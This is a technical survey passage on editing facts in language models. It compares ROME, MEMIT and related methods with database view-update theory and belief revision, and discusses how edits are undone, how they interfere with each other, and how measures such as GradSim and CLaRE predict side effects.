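The rule about Mara's language was too strict. If she moved to Hungary at 40 and became a citizen there, her main language is probably still Portuguese. If the model had confused her with another Mara who grew up in Budapest, her language should change too. The request is the same in both cases, so whether changing her language is entailed or unwanted depends on information the request leaves out.

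Hase and colleagues argue that this difficulty would remain even for a perfectly rational agent. What an agent should conclude from new information depends on what it already believes, and two rational agents can start from different beliefs. They illustrate this with the raven paradox. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "everything that isn't black isn't a raven", so seeing a green apple should count as evidence that all ravens are black. How much it counts depends on how many objects the observer hasn't seen. The apple counts for almost nothing if billions of objects remain, but it settles the question if it was the last unseen object in the world and every raven so far was black.

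An editor must therefore find out what else the model "believes" before calling an unexpected answer a mistake. Hase and colleagues knew of no earlier work on model editing that had checked this. In other cases nobody knows the right answer. If the British prime minister no longer lived at 10 Downing Street, there would be several plausible new addresses and little reason to prefer one.

It is also unclear who is responsible for consistency. If a language model is like an agent, contradictory answers are its own failure, but if it is more like a database, Hase and colleagues write, the people who maintain it have to keep it consistent. They add that training a model to predict text doesn't obviously teach it to revise beliefs, so a few more training steps on one sentence may not trigger any such ability.

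One study tested editing in an artificial world where the right answer is known. It used a corpus of 204 million tokens, generated from Wikidata entities, in which some facts depended on others. For example, where someone studied affected their likely occupation. A model with 83 million weights learned over 90% of the 100,000 true facts in the corpus.

They also gave the same data to a Bayesian model, which keeps exact probabilities and updates them by the laws of probability. For each of 5,000 edits, it calculated how likely every related fact should become. The researchers then edited the language model by fine-tuning a small addition to its feed-forward weights and compared the two. The table covers the edits that should have changed the most likely answer to a dependent question:

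| | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the edited fact | 90% | 100% |
| Accuracy on the dependent fact | 97% | 1% |
| Average error in the dependent fact's probability | 0.34 | 0.59 |
| Accuracy on the same relation for another subject | 91% | 90% |

One edit changed where Grace Stone Coates had studied. This should have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician, but the model didn't make this inference. It also didn't assign a high probability to the statement that the new fact "is true", even though it had learned the fact.

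The usual tests would have missed this because the edit succeeded and other subjects were almost unaffected. The language model was tiny, and Hase and colleagues say a larger model might do better.

The experiment has a single right answer because the researchers specified which facts depend on which, the Bayesian model's prior, and how much evidence each edit counts as. One setting treated an edit as 1,000 observations, and another used just enough observations to make the new fact at least 95% probable. Different choices would give different right answers. For an ordinary language model, nobody has made these choices, and the edit request doesn't include them.

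### Belief revision and view updates

In philosophy, belief revision is the study of how to change beliefs in response to new information. The best-known theory, from Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson in 1985, sets out conditions that any rational revision should meet. The main ideas are that the new information is accepted, the resulting beliefs are consistent, and nothing changes unnecessarily.

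Delhibabu (2015), in *Dynamics of Belief*, connects this theory to the view update problem, with an example much like the small company. Matthias and Gerhard each chair a research group, and Aravindan works in Matthias's group. The request is for Aravindan to work under Gerhard. Gerhard could take over Aravindan's group, Aravindan could join Gerhard's, or both could belong to a third group that Gerhard chairs.

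Delhibabu is concerned about changes that none of these options needs. For example, a program might also remove Aravindan's colleague from the first group, and "no rational person will agree with such an algorithm". Delhibabu concludes that view updates need a "relevance policy", which limits an update to facts that bear on the request. Like the database rule against unnecessary row changes, this policy rules out pointless updates but does not determine which sensible update to make.

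Delhibabu and Lakemeyer (2013), in *A Rational and Efficient Algorithm for View Revision in Databases*, work out the conditions in more detail. They divide a knowledge base into rules that can't change, facts that can, and integrity constraints. To add a new statement, a program finds every minimal set of existing statements that conflicts with it, and removes at least one changeable statement from each set. They prove that a procedure satisfies their conditions for rational revision if and only if it works this way. Since the program may choose which statement to remove, the conditions permit more than one result.

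Mara's new Hungarian citizenship conflicts with the combination of two statements, that her main language is Portuguese and that Hungarian citizens mainly speak Hungarian. If both can change, a rational revision may either change her language or drop the general rule and allow her to be an exception. Declaring either statement unchangeable forces the revision to give up the other.

If both are unchangeable, Delhibabu and Lakemeyer's conditions require the program to leave the knowledge base as it was. ROME has no corresponding step. Its formula takes a key and a new value and returns a weight change even if the new fact is incompatible with the facts the editor wants to keep.

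## Undoing edits and combining them

Most of the examples so far involve a single request. In practice, people make many edits to the same database or model, and some turn out to be mistakes. They need to know whether two edits made in turn give the same result as one combined edit, and whether they can undo an edit.

Bancilhon and Spyratos build both needs into their theory. They place two demands on the set of updates that users may make through a view:

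1. If users may make update *u* and update *v*, they may also make the two together as a single update.
2. After any permitted update, in any base state, some permitted update returns the view to what it was.

The update that undoes an edit can depend on the state before the edit. After a user changes Ann's boss to Bo, changing it to Max undoes the edit if her boss was Max before, but not if it was Fay.

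The update policy must also produce the same base whether the user makes two updates separately or together. If *T*ᵤ is the translation that the policy picks for *u*, and *vu* is the update that makes *u* first and then *v*, then the policy must satisfy *T*ᵥᵤ(*s*) = *T*ᵥ(*T*ᵤ(*s*)).

### Why undo requires a constant complement

In their main theorem, Bancilhon and Spyratos prove that every policy that meets these demands holds some complement constant. Conversely, holding a complement constant gives such a policy, as long as every permitted update is translatable under that complement.

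The proof first shows that undoing a change in the view also undoes it in the base. Suppose *u* takes the base from *s* to *s′*, and *v* then returns the view to its starting point. The combined update *vu* leaves the view unchanged, so an acceptable translation of it must leave *s* unchanged. That translation is *T*ᵤ followed by *T*ᵥ, so *T*ᵥ must take *s′* back to exactly *s*, including everything the view doesn't show.

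The second step sorts the base states into groups. Two states belong to the same group if a permitted update leads from one to the other. Since users can combine and cancel updates, each state belongs to exactly one group. The complement is the view that shows only which group the base is in:

- It stays constant, because no permitted update leads out of a group.
- Together with the user's view, it identifies the base state. If two states in one group looked the same to the user, an update would lead from one to the other without changing the view. An acceptable translation changes nothing in that case, so the two states must be the same.

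In the shop example, a policy of holding profit constant groups a cost of 100 and a price of 150 with other cost and price pairs such as 90 and 140, or 160 and 210. This group can be described as "profit is 50". Under other policies, the groups may have no natural description, and the person who wrote the policy may never have thought of a complement.

Lechtenbörger (2003) states in *The impact of the constant complement approach towards view updating* that constant-complement policies exist if and only if users can undo all the effects of their view updates with further view updates.

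### Sensible policies that don't allow undo

The GetPut and PutGet laws for programs that read a view and write it back don't guarantee undo. That takes a third law, PutPut, which says that writing one version of the view and then another gives the same source as writing only the second. Write *get*(*s*) for the view of a source *s*, and *put*(*s*, *v*) for the source that results from writing the view *v* into *s*. Undo then follows in two steps:

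- *put*(*put*(*s*, *v*), *get*(*s*)) = *put*(*s*, *get*(*s*)) = *s*

The first step uses PutPut and the second uses GetPut. Programming language researchers call a lens that satisfies all three laws very well-behaved.

Keller (1987), in *Comment on Bancilhon and Spyratos' "Update Semantics and Relational Views"*, objected to the requirement that users be able to cancel every update. Without this requirement, other reasonable translations become acceptable, and Keller presented a policy that neither preserves a complement nor lets users cancel every update.

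A simple example of such a policy (not Keller's own) is a shop that keeps its price when costs fall and keeps its profit when costs rise. This policy satisfies both GetPut and PutGet. Suppose a product costs 100 and sells for 150. When the cost falls to 90, the price stays at 150 and the profit grows to 60. When the cost returns to 100, the shop keeps the profit of 60 by charging 160. A user who sees only costs is back at the starting point, but the customer pays 10 more. After ten cycles, the price would be 250. Many real shops probably behave somewhat like this.

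*Lens put-put laws* (2012) notes that many authors consider PutPut too strong for a range of applications. It proposes weaker versions, some of which don't mix insertions with deletions, and shows that these versions don't imply a constant complement. So Bancilhon and Spyratos's theorem establishes what undo requires, but it doesn't show that every good policy must meet that requirement.

### A test for model editors

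The theorem suggests a test for model editors that doesn't require knowing how they work. The test is to edit a fact and then change it back with the same editor. If the view returns exactly to its original state but anything else about the model differs, the editor held no complement of that view constant. Passing the test for one fact is weaker evidence, since the editor might fail on another.

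Whether ROME holds a complement constant depends on the view. It does if the view is the edited layer's whole output vector for the subject's key. An edit and its reversal use the same key if they use the same sample texts, so both leave the same outputs unchanged. If the second edit wrote back the original output vector, it would restore the weights exactly.

But the user asks for an answer, and many output vectors give the same answer. Take the layer with three weights, where the output for France is 3 and ROME raises it to 5 so that the model says "Lyon". Suppose any output below 4 makes the model say "Paris" again, and the search for a new value finds 2.5. The reversal then restores the answer for France but not the layer's original weights. With the sample of old keys used earlier, the output for Belgium goes from 1 to 2.98 after the edit and to about 0.5 after the reversal.

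### Changing the answer back with a second edit

Caddeo and colleagues ran this kind of experiment on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. They used edits from CounterFact, such as changing Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English. After each edit, they made a second edit with the two answers swapped, without saving the old weights or subtracting the first change.

The original answer counts as back if it is again more probable than the new one:

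| Method and model | Neighbours after the edit | Original answer back | Back on paraphrases | Neighbours after the reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 75.6% | 99.9% | 96.1% | 78.4% |
| ROME, GPT-J | 79.0% | 99.9% | 97.9% | 83.9% |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 77.0% | 98.9% | 96.2% | 78.4% |
| MEMIT, GPT-J | 81.3% | 99.7% | 98.3% | 83.5% |
| Fine-tuning one layer, GPT-J | 10.2% | 100% | 99.5% | 99.3% |

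These tables don't include the unedited model, so their scores are easy to misread. In Meng and colleagues' earlier results on the same benchmark, unedited GPT-2 XL preferred the true answer on only 77.8% of the main prompts and 75.3% of the paraphrases. The reversed model scored 99.9% and 96.1%, which is too high for a restored model. In about a fifth of the cases, the second edit probably made the model prefer a true answer that it hadn't preferred originally. The two experiments used different samples, but ROME's neighbour scores after the edit were almost the same in both (75.4% and 75.6%), so sampling is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

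The 99.3% for fine-tuning is suspicious for a similar reason. CounterFact's neighbours share the original answer, so training the model to say "French" again can raise the score simply by making it say "French" more often. A test of whether a reversal caused damage would also need neighbours with different correct answers, such as native speakers of Dutch.

Caddeo and colleagues compare perplexity with that of the unedited model. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, and a successful undo should return it to its starting value. With ROME and MEMIT, the median after the reversal was within 0.04% of that value. With fine-tuning, the reversal restored the original answer, but median perplexity rose from 2.1% above the starting value after the edit to 7.9% above it after the reversal. Caddeo and colleagues conclude that the reversal does not fully undo the edit's effects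 on the model's behaviour.

ROME also caused collapses, in which perplexity rose above 1,000, on the same 4 of 1,000 items in both models. Two of the edits changed a twin city of Chicago or Moscow, and the other two changed the locations of places called Arthur and Bay. The reversal reduced the damage for the twin cities but didn't repair it. For Arthur, it raised the average perplexity from about 28,000 to almost 18 million. Caddeo and colleagues suggest that a change spreads because these relations link many places. All four prompts also open with a one-word subject, so the problem might instead be the key that ROME computes for the first word of a text. MEMIT caused no collapses.

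Subtracting a single saved weight change would be a much better way to undo an edit. It recovers the old weights up to rounding error, whatever method produced the change, but it requires a record kept outside the model, like a database's log of past changes.

### Recovering the old answer without a record

Sometimes the person undoing an edit has no such record, for example because an attacker made the edit. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried to recover the original answer from the edited weights alone.

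They used singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple pieces ordered by size. A ROME edit adds one large piece of this kind. In GPT-2 XL, the largest piece of the edited matrix pointed in nearly the same direction as the edit, with a cosine similarity of 0.98. In Llama 3, the similarity was only 0.20, and the edit seemed to be spread over several of the largest pieces.

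Removing those pieces should therefore remove much of the edit. Youssef and colleagues tested this on 310 single edits. With the 15 largest pieces removed, the model's original next word returned in 94% of cases for GPT-2 XL, 79% for GPT-J, 80% for Llama 3 and 63% for Qwen2.5. The method was better at removing the new answer than at recovering the old one. Llama 3 still gave the edited answer in 6% of cases, so it gave neither answer in about 14%.

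If someone replaces Max with Bo in an ordinary table of managers, the old answer can't be recovered from the table. A ROME edit adds a strong signal for the new answer but can leave the old one recoverable from the weights, which fits Xie and colleagues' finding that edited models sometimes return to their old answers. Removing the largest pieces of the edited weights to recover the old answer also removes whatever else those pieces contained, so it doesn't restore the original weights.

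Removing the largest pieces also undoes every other edit in the same matrix. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tries to undo some edits and keep the rest. Its method keeps the largest pieces but learns to shrink individual entries within them. It trains on prompts about the facts to undo, using as targets the answers the model gives when the largest pieces are removed. The method doesn't require knowing what the other edits are.

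They made 100 edits and then undid 50. As a comparison, they used AlphaEdit to write the old answers back. The table gives results for Llama 3 8B on CounterFact. "Undone" is the share of the 50 facts on which the model's next word matched the original model's, and "kept" is the share of the other 50 on which it still matched the edited model's:

| Edits made with | Undone by shrinking | Kept | Undone by a second edit | Kept |
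|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 76% | 84% | 76% | 91% |
| MEMIT | 59% | 55% | 59% | 77% |
| AlphaEdit | 50% | 57% | 51% | 79% |

The second edit did better here, but on zsRE, where subjects repeat more, shrinking usually kept more of the remaining edits. For ROME edits in GPT-2 XL, shrinking kept 77% and the second edit kept 47%. Jiang and colleagues conclude that a moderate number of edits are separable inside the matrix. The results for ROME support this reasonably well, but in Llama 3 nearly half of the MEMIT and AlphaEdit edits that should have stayed were lost. Those two methods spread each edit over several layers, which probably makes an edit harder to isolate.

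### Edits that come out cleanly

Undoing an edit is simple if the edit leaves the original weights unchanged. Luo, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Reversible Lifelong Model Editing via Semantic Routing-Based LoRA*, store each edit as a separate module, a small matrix whose output the edited layer adds to its own. Their system, SoLA, saves the module with a key taken from the last token of the edited question. The module switches on when a later question produces a vector close enough to that key. Both the module and the key stay fixed after training.

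Deleting the key undoes the edit. For example, the base model placed the star Nu Cancri in Hydra, the edited model correctly placed it in Cancer, and deleting the key brought back Hydra. Luo and colleagues show this for four questions, and the model still gave the edited answer to a fifth, whose key they kept. The design guarantees this result because the base weights never change, whereas five questions would be weak evidence for a method that changes them.

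Luo and colleagues call this the first reversible editing of its kind. That seems too strong, since Caddeo and colleagues point out that removing what earlier systems such as GRACE added also undoes their edits.

For Bancilhon and Spyratos, users undo an update by making another request through the view, so SoLA's deletion is not an undo in their sense. If a SoLA user instead asked the system to restore the answer "Hydra", it would train another module, and the base state would contain two modules, whereas it had none before the first edit.

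### How later edits disturb earlier ones

SoLA's modules stay apart, but edits to one weight matrix add up. Hu and colleagues worked out what a series of ROME edits does to the output for any key *k*. Each edit *i* starts from the weights that the previous edit left, *W*ᵢ₋₁, and has to make up the difference δᵢ = *v*ᵢ − *W*ᵢ₋₁*k*ᵢ between the value it wants and the current output. It moves the output for *k* by this difference times the overlap *p* between the two keys. After *n* edits, the output for a fact that nobody edited has therefore moved by

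- *p*(*k*₁, *k*)δ₁ + *p*(*k*₂, *k*)δ₂ + … + *p*(*k*ₙ, *k*)δₙ

For a fact set by the *j*-th edit, only the terms after *j* count as error, because edit *j* set the output exactly to its target value. The first edit can therefore pick up error from all the later ones, and the last edit from none.

This also means that ROME generally fails the demand about combined updates. Take the three-weight layer again, with outputs of 3 for France and 1 for Belgium, but suppose now that the old keys are spread equally in all directions. The overlap between France and Belgium is then ½. The requests are to raise France to 5 and to have Belgium at 1:

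| Order of the edits | France (wanted: 5) | Belgium (wanted: 1) |
|---|---|---|
| France, then Belgium | 4.5 | 1 |
| Belgium, then France | 5 | 2 |
| Both together | 5 | 1 |

In the first row, the France edit raises Belgium to 2, and correcting Belgium lowers France to 4.5. In the second row, Belgium is already at 1, so the first edit changes nothing, and the second edit moves Belgium away from that value. Solving for both edits together satisfies both requests. The same mechanism may partly explain why MEMIT and AlphaEdit can make far more edits together than one after another.

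Hu and colleagues write that the interference accumulates linearly and eventually tends to infinity. That would follow if the interference terms mostly pointed the same way, but the overlaps they measured were centred on zero, so many terms could cancel. If the terms were random and independent, the total would grow roughly with the square root of the number of edits, which is slower than linear growth but still unbounded.

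Cao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *On the Superimposed Noise Accumulation Problem in Sequential Knowledge Editing*, measured the interference in models edited with MEMIT and AlphaEdit. For the key *k*ₑ of one edit, they add up what all the weight changes Δᵢ contribute to the output, and compare the squared length with that of the edit's own contribution:

- noise = ‖Δ₁*k*ₑ + … + Δₙ*k*ₑ‖² − ‖Δₑ*k*ₑ‖²

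As the average noise rose, the success rate of the edits fell slowly at first, then sharply once the noise passed a certain level. Models edited with MEMIT could no longer write coherent text when the noise was high.

The measure can miss interference because it compares only lengths. If an edit contributes (1, 0) and the others contribute (−1, 1), the total is (0, 1). The measured noise is zero, even though the total is perpendicular to the edit's own contribution.

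Cao and colleagues trace the noise to how strongly a key activates other edits and how much the values written by different edits overlap. AlphaEdit activates the wrong edits much less than MEMIT does, but its success rate still falls as edits accumulate. Their method, DeltaEdit, therefore reduces the overlap between values. When earlier edits already contribute a lot at a new key, it restricts the search to values nearly perpendicular to the earlier ones. This is possible because the requested answer doesn't determine a single value. Cao and colleagues report a 16.8% improvement over the strongest existing method.

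This can work for only a limited number of edits. Each output of the edited layer in GPT-2 XL has 1,600 numbers, so at most 1,600 values can be perpendicular to one another. DeltaEdit excludes at most three quarters of the available directions to leave the search some room, so after about 1,200 edits with independent values, new values can no longer avoid all the old ones.

### Taking out an early edit

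Overlap also makes it less reliable to subtract an edit after later edits have been made. In the example above, the France edit came before the Belgium edit. If the editor saved both weight changes and now subtracts only the France one, France ends up at 2.5 instead of its original 3, and Belgium at 0 instead of the 1 that the second edit was meant to produce. This happens because the second edit included a correction for the first, and that correction remains in the weights after the first edit is removed.

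In general, subtracting ROME edit 1 leaves the output for edit 2 wrong by *p*(*k*₁, *k*₂)δ₁. Subtracting the edits latest first avoids this error but removes edits the user wanted to keep. A safer procedure is to save the original weights and the list of requests, delete the unwanted request, and solve for the remaining ones together.

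## Whether the database conditions predict failed edits

The equations for one linear layer give an exact condition for editing a fact without disturbing a protected set, and benchmarks record which edits fail or do damage. If the condition predicted the failures, an editor could turn down a bad request before touching the weights, as a database does. The argument that it should has four steps:

1. Anyone with the weights can measure whether a request is translatable in a real model.
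2. The more the edited fact overlaps with other facts inside the model, the more the edit changes them, including those that should stay the same.
3. An entailed fact changes only if it depends on the weights that the edit changes.
4. Measurements of translatability and overlap therefore predict which edits fail on benchmarks.

No published work appears to test the whole argument, but there is evidence for and against each step.

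### Measuring whether an edit is possible

In one layer, a request is translatable if part of its key lies outside the span of the protected keys. Checking this requires only the keys, which anyone can collect by running the model. But the result depends heavily on the cut-off for counting directions that the protected keys barely use as outside their span. With no cut-off, typically no request is translatable, as Liu and colleagues noted in *BetaEdit*. Almost every request is translatable with AlphaEdit's default cut-off, judging by Yang and colleagues' results. Neither version of the test can predict which edits will fail, because each gives nearly the same answer for every request.

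Theory also gives a reason to expect the keys to span the space. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (2024) proves that a matrix with *d* inputs and *d* outputs can store roughly *d*² facts, far more than it has dimensions, if their keys overlap. If the keys are at right angles to one another, it can store only *d*. The matrix can store the extra facts because its output only has to favour the right token, not match a particular vector. In a layer that works like this, holding every output vector fixed would rule out every edit, even though many edits might leave all the answers unchanged.

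A graded measure avoids the cut-off. ROME's formula minimises the total squared movement of the old outputs, and putting its solution back into that total gives the minimum itself:

- least disturbance = ‖*r*‖² / (*k*∗ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*∗)

As before, *r* is the requested change in the output and *C* summarises the old keys. The measure is the least that any edit to this layer can disturb the old outputs while fully producing the new value. In the three-weight layer, with the sample that contains Germany's key 99 times, raising the output for France by 2 disturbs the old outputs by at least 3.96, while raising the output for Germany by 2 disturbs them by at least 396. The measure therefore differs between requests even when the old keys span the whole space.

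Like AlphaEdit's projection, the measure depends on the sample of old keys, so a request with a low score could still damage facts missing from the sample.

### Many small overlaps can block an edit

Most published measures compare facts two at a time, usually by the cosine of the angle between two vectors. This is easier than the calculation above, but it measures a different quantity.

Suppose a layer has 100 protected keys, each of length 1 and all at right angles to one another. The key for the edited fact is their sum divided by 10, so it also has length 1. The layer's output for this key is the sum of the 100 protected outputs divided by 10, so it can't change while they stay fixed. The edit would look safe if the keys were compared only in pairs, because the new key's cosine with each protected key is 0.1.

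An edit is still possible for a key that has a cosine of 0.9 with one protected key and 0 with the other 99, although such a key looks much more dangerous. A part of length 0.44 lies outside the span of the protected keys, so the weight change must be about 2.3 times as large as for a key at right angles to all of them.

This problem affects Huang and colleagues' limit on how far an edit can move its own output. Under exact protection, the limit is proportional to √(1 − *d*²), where *d* is the largest overlap with any single protected key. In the 100-key example, *d* is 0.1, so the formula gives a limit of 99.5% of the full change. The true limit is zero, so the inequality is correct but far too loose to be useful here.

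The difficulty remains in high-dimensional spaces. *Attention Is Not Retention* (2026) reports that about 40 million vectors can fit into 7,000 dimensions with almost no overlap between any two. But among any 7,001 of them, at least one is a linear combination of the others.

In this example, the least disruptive edit moves each of the 100 protected outputs by only a tenth of the requested change. That may be too little to change any of their answers. If so, the edit would pass a benchmark with no measured side effects, even though the exact condition rules it out.

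### Overlap and unwanted changes

Pairwise overlap nevertheless predicts side effects fairly well. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, from March 2026, introduces CLaRE, which measures the overlap between two facts as the cosine between their activations. It takes each activation at the subject's last token, in the last layer that causal tracing identifies as important. This requires only part of one run of the model per fact, so the researchers could compare all 11,427 facts in their collection.

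For each of three models, they chose 1,000 pairs, each consisting of a fact to edit and a control fact. They made the edits with five methods and measured how far the control fact moved. One measure was the change in the log-probability of its original answer, and the other was the distance between the model's full lists of output scores before and after the edit. Both ignore the direction of the change. The table gives rank correlations, which equal 1 if a more similar pair always moves more. GradSim is an older measure based on gradients, and the ranges cover the five editing methods:

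| Model | Change measured | GradSim | CLaRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Original answer | 0.53–0.56 | 0.75–0.82 |
| GPT-2 XL | All output scores | 0.54–0.56 | 0.85–0.92 |
| GPT-J | Original answer | 0.51–0.60 | 0.80–0.85 |
| GPT-J | All output scores | 0.63–0.69 | 0.86–0.92 |
| Llama 3 8B | Original answer | 0.31–0.47 | 0.70–0.80 |
| Llama 3 8B | All output scores | 0.39–0.47 | 0.80–0.88 |

These correlations are probably higher than an editor would see on ordinary requests, because the researchers chose the pairs to cover a wide range of shifts in a trial with AlphaEdit. Most pairs in the collection have a similarity between 0.2 and 0.6, and the control facts hardly moved when similarity was below about 0.7. A random sample would therefore consist mostly of pairs that CLaRE can't usefully rank. The exact figures are also uncertain, because the paper's layer-by-layer analysis uses the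 same pairs but gives correlations of only 0.62 to 0.71 for the output scores of Llama 3.

High similarity is a sign of risk, but the probabilities of some similar facts barely change. After an edit made London the capital of Denmark in GPT-2 XL, the log-probability of Stockholm as the capital of Sweden changed by only 0.07, despite a similarity of 0.88. The paper describes five other effects as minimal, but their shifts range from 1.03 to 2.12. If these are natural logarithms, a shift of 2.12 means the probability changed by a factor of about eight.

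In *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2024) looked for damage across a whole fact graph. They edited GPT-2 XL and measured the change in perplexity on about 30,000 facts. They linked the facts both by the original graph and by the similarity of their embeddings (the vectors that represent them). Distance in the original graph had no consistent relation to the damage. They also report that even the best existing method severely affected 16.51% of unrelated facts.

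Their evidence for embedding similarity is mixed. These are the average changes in perplexity after ROME edits to facts that lie close together in the graph, where a higher number means more damage:

| | Next to the edit | Not connected to it |
|---|---|---|
| Original graph, 1 edit | −2.20 | 4.69 |
| Similarity graph, 1 edit | 1.05 | −0.96 |
| Original graph, 50 edits | 99.09 | 64.81 |
| Similarity graph, 50 edits | 81.91 | 90.04 |

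After one edit, the similarity graph correctly predicts where the damage occurs, but the original graph does not. After 50 edits, only the original graph does. By then, ROME had damaged the model so badly that distance of any kind may not be informative.

The study by Huang and colleagues comes closest to testing the whole argument, because it separates entailed from unwanted changes. Before editing GPT-J, they computed three numbers for each RippleEdits request. They then sorted the requests into thirds by each number and compared the results of five editing methods:

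| Computed before the edit | Entailed changes | Unwanted changes |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of keys | Most frequent at medium similarity | More frequent at higher similarity |
| Similarity of gradients | More frequent at higher similarity, for most methods | Weaker relation |
| How tightly the keys to preserve cluster | No comparable gain | More frequent in tighter clusters |

The clustering measure gave the clearest pattern for unwanted changes. The peak at medium similarity makes sense because one layer can't easily return different new values for two facts with nearly the same key. Huang and colleagues call all these patterns correlational, and none of the three numbers measures whether a key lies in the span of many others.

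### Why gradients matter

Unlike the similarity of two facts' keys, gradients show whether editing the first fact will make the second fact's answer more or less likely, at least for small edits.

Write *L*(*x*) for the log-probability of the answer to fact *x*. Its gradient *g*(*x*) lists how fast *L*(*x*) changes as each weight changes. To make the answer more likely, an editor can add *η g*(*x*) to the weights, where *η* is a small number. For any other fact *y*, a first-order approximation gives

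- change in *L*(*y*) ≈ *η* (*g*(*x*) · *g*(*y*))

The change in the log-probability for fact *y* is therefore proportional to the inner product of the two gradients. Suppose a model has two weights, *g*(*x*) is (3, 4) and *η* is 0.01. The log-probability for *x* then rises by 0.25. It rises by 0.24 for a fact with the gradient (4, 3), stays the same for one with (4, −3), and falls by 0.25 for one with (−3, −4).

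Inside one linear layer, the inner product splits into two factors. Let *a*(*x*) be the gradient of *L*(*x*) with respect to the layer's output, and let *k*(*x*) be the key, and consider only one token position per fact. Then

- *g*(*x*) · *g*(*y*) = (*a*(*x*) · *a*(*y*)) × (*k*(*x*) · *k*(*y*))

The overlap between the keys determines how much of the change reaches fact *y*, and the other factor determines how that change affects *y*'s answer. Even when two facts have almost identical keys, editing one leaves the other's answer unchanged if *a*(*x*) and *a*(*y*) are at right angles.

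### GradSim and entailed changes

*Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) bases its GradSim measure on this idea. GradSim is the cosine similarity between the gradients for two facts, computed before the edit.

The derivation supports GradSim only loosely. GradSim is a cosine, so it ignores the lengths of the gradients, which the formula includes. It also uses the original answers rather than the ones the edit should make more likely. For an edit that makes Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria, it uses "United States" for his citizenship and "English" for his language, not "Syria" and "Arabic". Finally, the derivation assumes a small step along a gradient, while ROME and MEMIT calculate the whole weight change at once.

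GradSim still predicted entailed changes well. Qin and colleagues used ROME and MEMIT to apply edits from RippleEdits to GPT-2 XL and LLaMA 2 7B. For each related question, they counted the correct answers among 50 samples and measured how much more likely the correct answer had become. These scores correlated with GradSim at up to 0.85 on the four criteria that require a change, but they found no significant correlation on preservation and relation specificity, where the answer should stay the same.

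The results form two clusters, probably because some edits succeeded and others failed. If the clusters also differ in GradSim, that difference alone would produce a correlation, so the coefficient of 0.85 may overstate how well GradSim ranks the successful edits.

Three kinds of failure show what similar gradients can and can't do:

- **Negation.** After the DiCaprio edit, models also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The gradients for a fact and its negation were very similar. (The paper's abstract associates such failures with very low GradSim, but its results for negation show the opposite.)
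- **Repeating the new answer.** When asked which language DiCaprio speaks, an edited model may answer "Syria" again. For the language question, the gradient for "Syria" was much closer to the edited fact's gradient than the gradient for "Arabic" was.
- **Other languages.** In Baichuan, a Chinese and English model, edits in one language rarely carried over to the other, and GradSim was mostly near zero.

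Methods that edit at the subject's last token cannot easily avoid the negation failure. The prompts "Leonardo DiCaprio is a citizen of" and "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" are identical up to that token, so the edit makes the same change there for both, and only the later parts of the model can treat them differently.

*Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) tests negation more systematically by pairing ordinary and negated edits with ordinary and negated questions. A model that had really learned a fact should rarely give the edited answer when the edit and the question contradict each other. The paper concludes that most of the apparent success of editing comes from shortcuts.

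Experiments that change the overlap are more informative than correlations. Verma and colleagues trained a model to bring its keys for different languages closer together. More of an English edit then reached the other languages, but the improvement in answers in those languages was mixed, and the model got somewhat worse at other tasks. In Llama 3.1 8B, Chinese keys overlapped with English keys more than Hindi keys did, but ROME's CounterFact edits succeeded less often in Chinese (34%) than in Hindi (50%).

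An entailed fact changes only if it depends on the edited weights, but this rules out very little because nearly every prompt runs through the edited matrix. A stronger claim would be that entailed facts share more of the model's machinery with the edited fact than other facts do. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) gives some reason to doubt this. In a toy transformer trained on artificial facts, prompts with the same final answer had similar keys and values, while an unrelated fact was clearly separate. If large models work the same way, a country's new capital and its new seat of parliament might change together because both answers are "Lyon", while a person's citizenship and language might not, because their answers differ.

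The edit may also leave the old fact's storage unchanged. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that ROME and MEMIT edits work through over-attention, in which the model attends too strongly to the edited material, while the original facts remain encoded. The researchers used a few edits to train a sparse mask, which switches off a small set of weights, and the same mask also recovered the original answers for other edited facts. An entailed fact that depends on the old storage may therefore stay the same, however similar the gradients were before the edit.

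### Why GradSim and CLaRE disagree about unwanted changes

GradSim had no significant relation to changes in facts that should have stayed the same, while CLaRE had a strong one. The two studies probably disagree mostly because they measured different things.

Qin and colleagues kept the sign of each change, so a gain in the right answer's probability counted as positive and a loss as negative. The CLaRE study used absolute values. Suppose an edit should leave four other facts unchanged. Two have a similarity of 0.2 to the edited fact and shift by +0.1 and −0.1, and two have a similarity of 0.9 and shift by +2 and −2. Similarity then has a correlation of 0 with the signed shifts and 1 with their absolute values.

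The facts also differed. The preservation and relation specificity questions are all about the edited subject, so they are fairly close to the edit. CLaRE's pairs come from a collection with 6,140 subjects, and many pairs contain unrelated facts. Telling close facts from distant ones is easier than ranking the close ones.

GradSim's scores in the CLaRE study support this explanation. That study used absolute shifts and a mixed collection of facts, and GradSim's correlations with side effects ranged from 0.31 to 0.69. GradSim's own study had found no significant relation.

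CLaRE can't distinguish between facts about the same subject, which is where RippleEdits is hardest. Prompts that start with the same name have the same activation at the name's last token, so "Mara is a citizen of" and "Mara was born in" have a CLaRE similarity of 1. CLaRE may predict that an edit to Mara's citizenship will disturb something about her, but it can't show that her language should perhaps change while her birthplace should not.

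### Geometry doesn't determine what follows from an edit

Entailment can run in only one direction. An edit that moves someone to Lyon implies that they live in France, but an edit that moves them to France doesn't imply that they live in Lyon. GradSim and CLaRE both use a cosine, which is the same in both directions, so neither can be correct for both edits.

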